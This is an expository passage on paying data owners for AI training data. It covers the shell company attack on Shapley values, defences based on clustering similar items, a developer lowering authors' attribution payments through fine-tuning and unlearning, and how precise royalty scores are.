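An owner can raise its total score by splitting its data among several companies, even without copying any of it. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack and prove that it raises an owner's expected score under a condition that often holds when the benefit of extra data levels off. Suppose $s$ items of data are worth $1 - 2^{-s}$, so one item is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75 and three are worth 0.875. A owns two items and B owns one. If each owner counts as one player, A scores 0.5625 and B scores 0.3125. If A puts each of its items in a separate company, there are three players, and each scores about 0.292. A's total rises to about 0.583, and B's score falls by the same amount.

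Lee and colleagues would instead score every item separately and add up each owner's scores. Regrouping the same items then doesn't change their total score, and they prove that no other rule has this property while meeting group versions of the four Shapley axioms. But this is the method in the first row of the table, where owners can earn more by copying their items. Scoring each owner as a unit would give them a reason to set up shell companies.

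Burnat and Davidson try to remove the gain from copying by grouping similar items into clusters and calculating Shapley values for the clusters. They tested this in a simulated market with eight data providers, one of which cheated. The table gives the cheating provider's total payment divided by what it would have earned honestly.

| Attack | Accounts as players | Clusters of similar items | Clusters based on true ownership |
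|---|---|---|---|
| Three accounts, no copies | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Three accounts with exact copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Three accounts with near-copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Clustering removed the gain from copies but not the gain from simply splitting a collection, because the parts of a collection needn't resemble one another. Detecting a split requires other evidence, such as licence records, identity checks or links between accounts.

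The results also depend on how similar two items must be to share a cluster. In the simulation, a loose threshold merged independent providers and increased a plain split's gain to 1.84. In a test with news articles, thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90 removed the gain from near-copies, but stricter ones did not. With photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above worked. Burnat and Davidson can estimate a suitable range in advance by simulating which providers' items would merge, and this worked on held-out images. None of their tests used a generative language model.

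Even with perfect clustering, the platform must decide how to split credit between A and B, whose four pages state the same fact and may all belong in one cluster. That cluster earns the full credit of 1. Dividing it equally among pages gives A 3/4, while dividing it equally between owners gives A 1/2. Either way, the platform has to know who owns each page.

### When the developer can lower the scores

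In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) at Dartmouth College examined manipulation by the developer. They trained a small language model, with about 11 million parameters, on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, treating five as free to the developer and 15 as the work of authors it had to pay. They repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books.

The payment rule used TRAK or LoGra, two methods that score training texts by comparing gradients. For each of 1,000 points in the model's outputs, it split the money equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples. The developer paid nothing for credit that went to free books. An independent auditor had the true data and the model in use. The developer did not know the scoring method and could not test it.

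The developer could still lower the payments by fine-tuning the model on the authors' books. In the stronger versions, it also made the model unlearn the free books by adjusting the parameters to make those books harder to predict. The table shows how much less the authors received, along with two checks on the model. Accuracy is the share of next tokens, here single characters, that the model predicted correctly in held-out passages from the authors' books. Style match is how often GPT-4o, as judge, named the right book for a generated passage.

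| Further training | Cut in authors' share, TRAK | Cut in authors' share, LoGra | Accuracy | Style match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.681 | 0.674 |
| Fine-tuning on the authors' books | 9.1% | 6.9% | 0.605 | 0.824 |
| Fine-tuning and weak unlearning | 35.8% | 15.3% | 0.580 | 0.792 |
| Fine-tuning and strong unlearning | 62.5% | 16.7% | 0.484 | 0.821 |

With the strongest version, the hardest-hit author lost 88.6% under TRAK and 43.4% under LoGra. But the model's accuracy on the authors' books also fell from 0.681 to 0.484, so the developer probably lost some of the books' value. The style match doesn't show otherwise, because a judge can recognise *Dracula* from a few names in a badly written passage. Keating and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted, meaning that it memorised the training passages and did worse on new ones. Fine-tuning alone damaged the model less, but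 it also saved the developer much less.

This probably happens because a token's gradient is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token, so the gradient shrinks as the model learns the token. If fine-tuning raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9, a method that multiplies gradients gives the token a fifth of its earlier score, other things being equal, even though the model has learned more from it. Unlearning lowers $p$ for the free books, which makes their gradients larger. Keating and colleagues propose this explanation as a theory, and the payments moved in the direction it predicts.

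They didn't test Shapley scores. In-Run Data Shapley is the version most likely to share the weakness, because its first-order score for a text $z$ at a training step is also a product of gradients, $\eta\, g_y \cdot g_z$. A text that the model already predicts well therefore gets a small score at that step. But the method adds up the scores from all steps, so the text keeps its credit from early steps, when its gradient was large.

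Scoring the unlearning steps would also work against the developer. The parameters move the opposite way during unlearning, so a free text's first-order score becomes $-\eta\, g_y \cdot g_z$. If learning the free text would have helped the model produce the output, the text gets negative credit for being unlearned. This protection depends on scoring the whole run, including the further training. A company that scores outputs requested months later may have only a few saved copies of the model to work from, and the weakness returns if it uses only the last one. Nobody has yet tested how much protection full scoring gives in practice.

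Shapley values based on retraining, as in the Shapley Royalty Share, measure how much more probable an output becomes when the model trains on an owner's texts, rather than multiplying gradients. Fine-tuning on those texts should therefore usually raise the owner's score for similar outputs. A developer could still lower the score by adding free texts that paraphrase the owner's work, because the model would then learn much of the same material without the owner's texts. An auditor would need to know where those paraphrases came from, as well as how the developer computed the scores.

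### Paying less by score when the score is noisy

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, a framework for music creators published in July, make the precision of the score part of the payment rule. A creator receives a fixed fee $f$ plus a royalty:

$$\text{payment} = f + \rho\, \hat a\, \pi.$$

Here $\hat a$ is the measured contribution of the creator's whole catalogue, $\pi$ is the platform's revenue and $\rho$ is the royalty rate. Precision depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the true contribution divided by the variance of the measurement error. If the errors are random and independent of the true contribution, the suggested rate is

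$$\rho = \frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{\text{SNR}}{1 + \text{SNR}},$$

up to a maximum of 1, where $\alpha$ measures how much the creator dislikes uncertain income. With $\alpha = 2$, an SNR of 1 gives a royalty rate of 25%. An SNR of 0.05 gives about 2.4%, so nearly all of the payment would be a fixed fee.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a platform interested only in its immediate profit would pay no royalty, however precise the score, because a royalty makes the creator's income uncertain and the platform has to raise the fixed fee to compensate. Their formula for this rate applies when the platform, an auditor or a regulator also wants payments to follow contributions.

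The researchers then measured how precise current methods are. They trained an audio model on 22 artists' catalogues, then retrained it with each catalogue left out in turn. They took the resulting change in the model's loss on 200 generated pieces as that catalogue's true contribution. At most one of the 22 catalogues had a score precise enough for a royalty to do better than a fixed fee. In a second test, with a model that writes melodies and harmonies, none of 100 artists had a score that precise. The typical signal-to-noise ratio for the audio catalogues was about 0.05, and closing half of the welfare gap between current and perfect scores would take a 25- to 40-fold improvement.

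Some problems with the scores did not show up in the rankings. The two audio methods, EK-FAC and D-TRAK, ranked catalogues about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. Dividing a fixed pool of money in proportion to the scores would remove a difference in scale that affects every creator equally, but it wouldn't correct scores that move in the wrong direction. That happened for six of the 22 artists under EK-FAC and three under D-TRAK.

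These tests used leave-one-out effects as the truth, so they don't show how precisely anyone can estimate Shapley values. The audio test also compared one full model with one retrained model per catalogue, so chance differences between those runs could make the methods look less precise than they are.

Zhang and colleagues warn that creators who report their own scores could smooth out the ups and downs without changing the average, and would benefit from the steadier income. No linear contract can prevent this, so someone else has to calculate the scores. The platform could do it, but the Dartmouth experiment shows that a developer can shift payments by choosing how to train the model, even when an independent auditor computes every score correctly.

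### Whether an imperfect score beats a flat fee

Flat fees have their own problems. Parallel argues that only owners large enough to get a meeting can negotiate them, which leaves out most of the web. The company has an interest in saying so, but the problem is real. According to Zhang and colleagues, a single rate for everyone drives away distinctive artists first because they tend to have the best alternatives, and the platform can't rebuild their style from other artists' work. The fixed fees in the music framework avoid this because the platform sets each one according to what that creator could earn elsewhere. Working that out for millions of small websites may be as hard as scoring them.

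Noise also matters less when payments cover many answers. A retrieved text's score for one answer can have a standard error of about 0.09. If the errors for different answers are independent, the standard error of a publisher's average score over 10,000 answers is 0.0009. A platform could therefore divide a month's revenue among publishers quite accurately with scores that are too noisy to explain a single answer. Averaging helps less with training texts, because all the outputs come from the same model and share the random effects of its training. Averaging also doesn't correct biases, such as the gain from copying or the penalty for texts the model has learned well.

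A scheme can also limit the damage from bad scores. It could guarantee each verified owner a minimum fee and divide only the rest by score, which would protect small publishers from repeated underestimates. It could also fix the authors' total share of revenue in advance. In the Dartmouth experiment, the developer saved money because credit for free books reduced the authors' total. With a fixed share, shifting credit to free books would not save it money. The developer would still gain by favouring any paid collection it owned, and the developer and authors would have to agree on the size of the authors' share without relying on the same scores.
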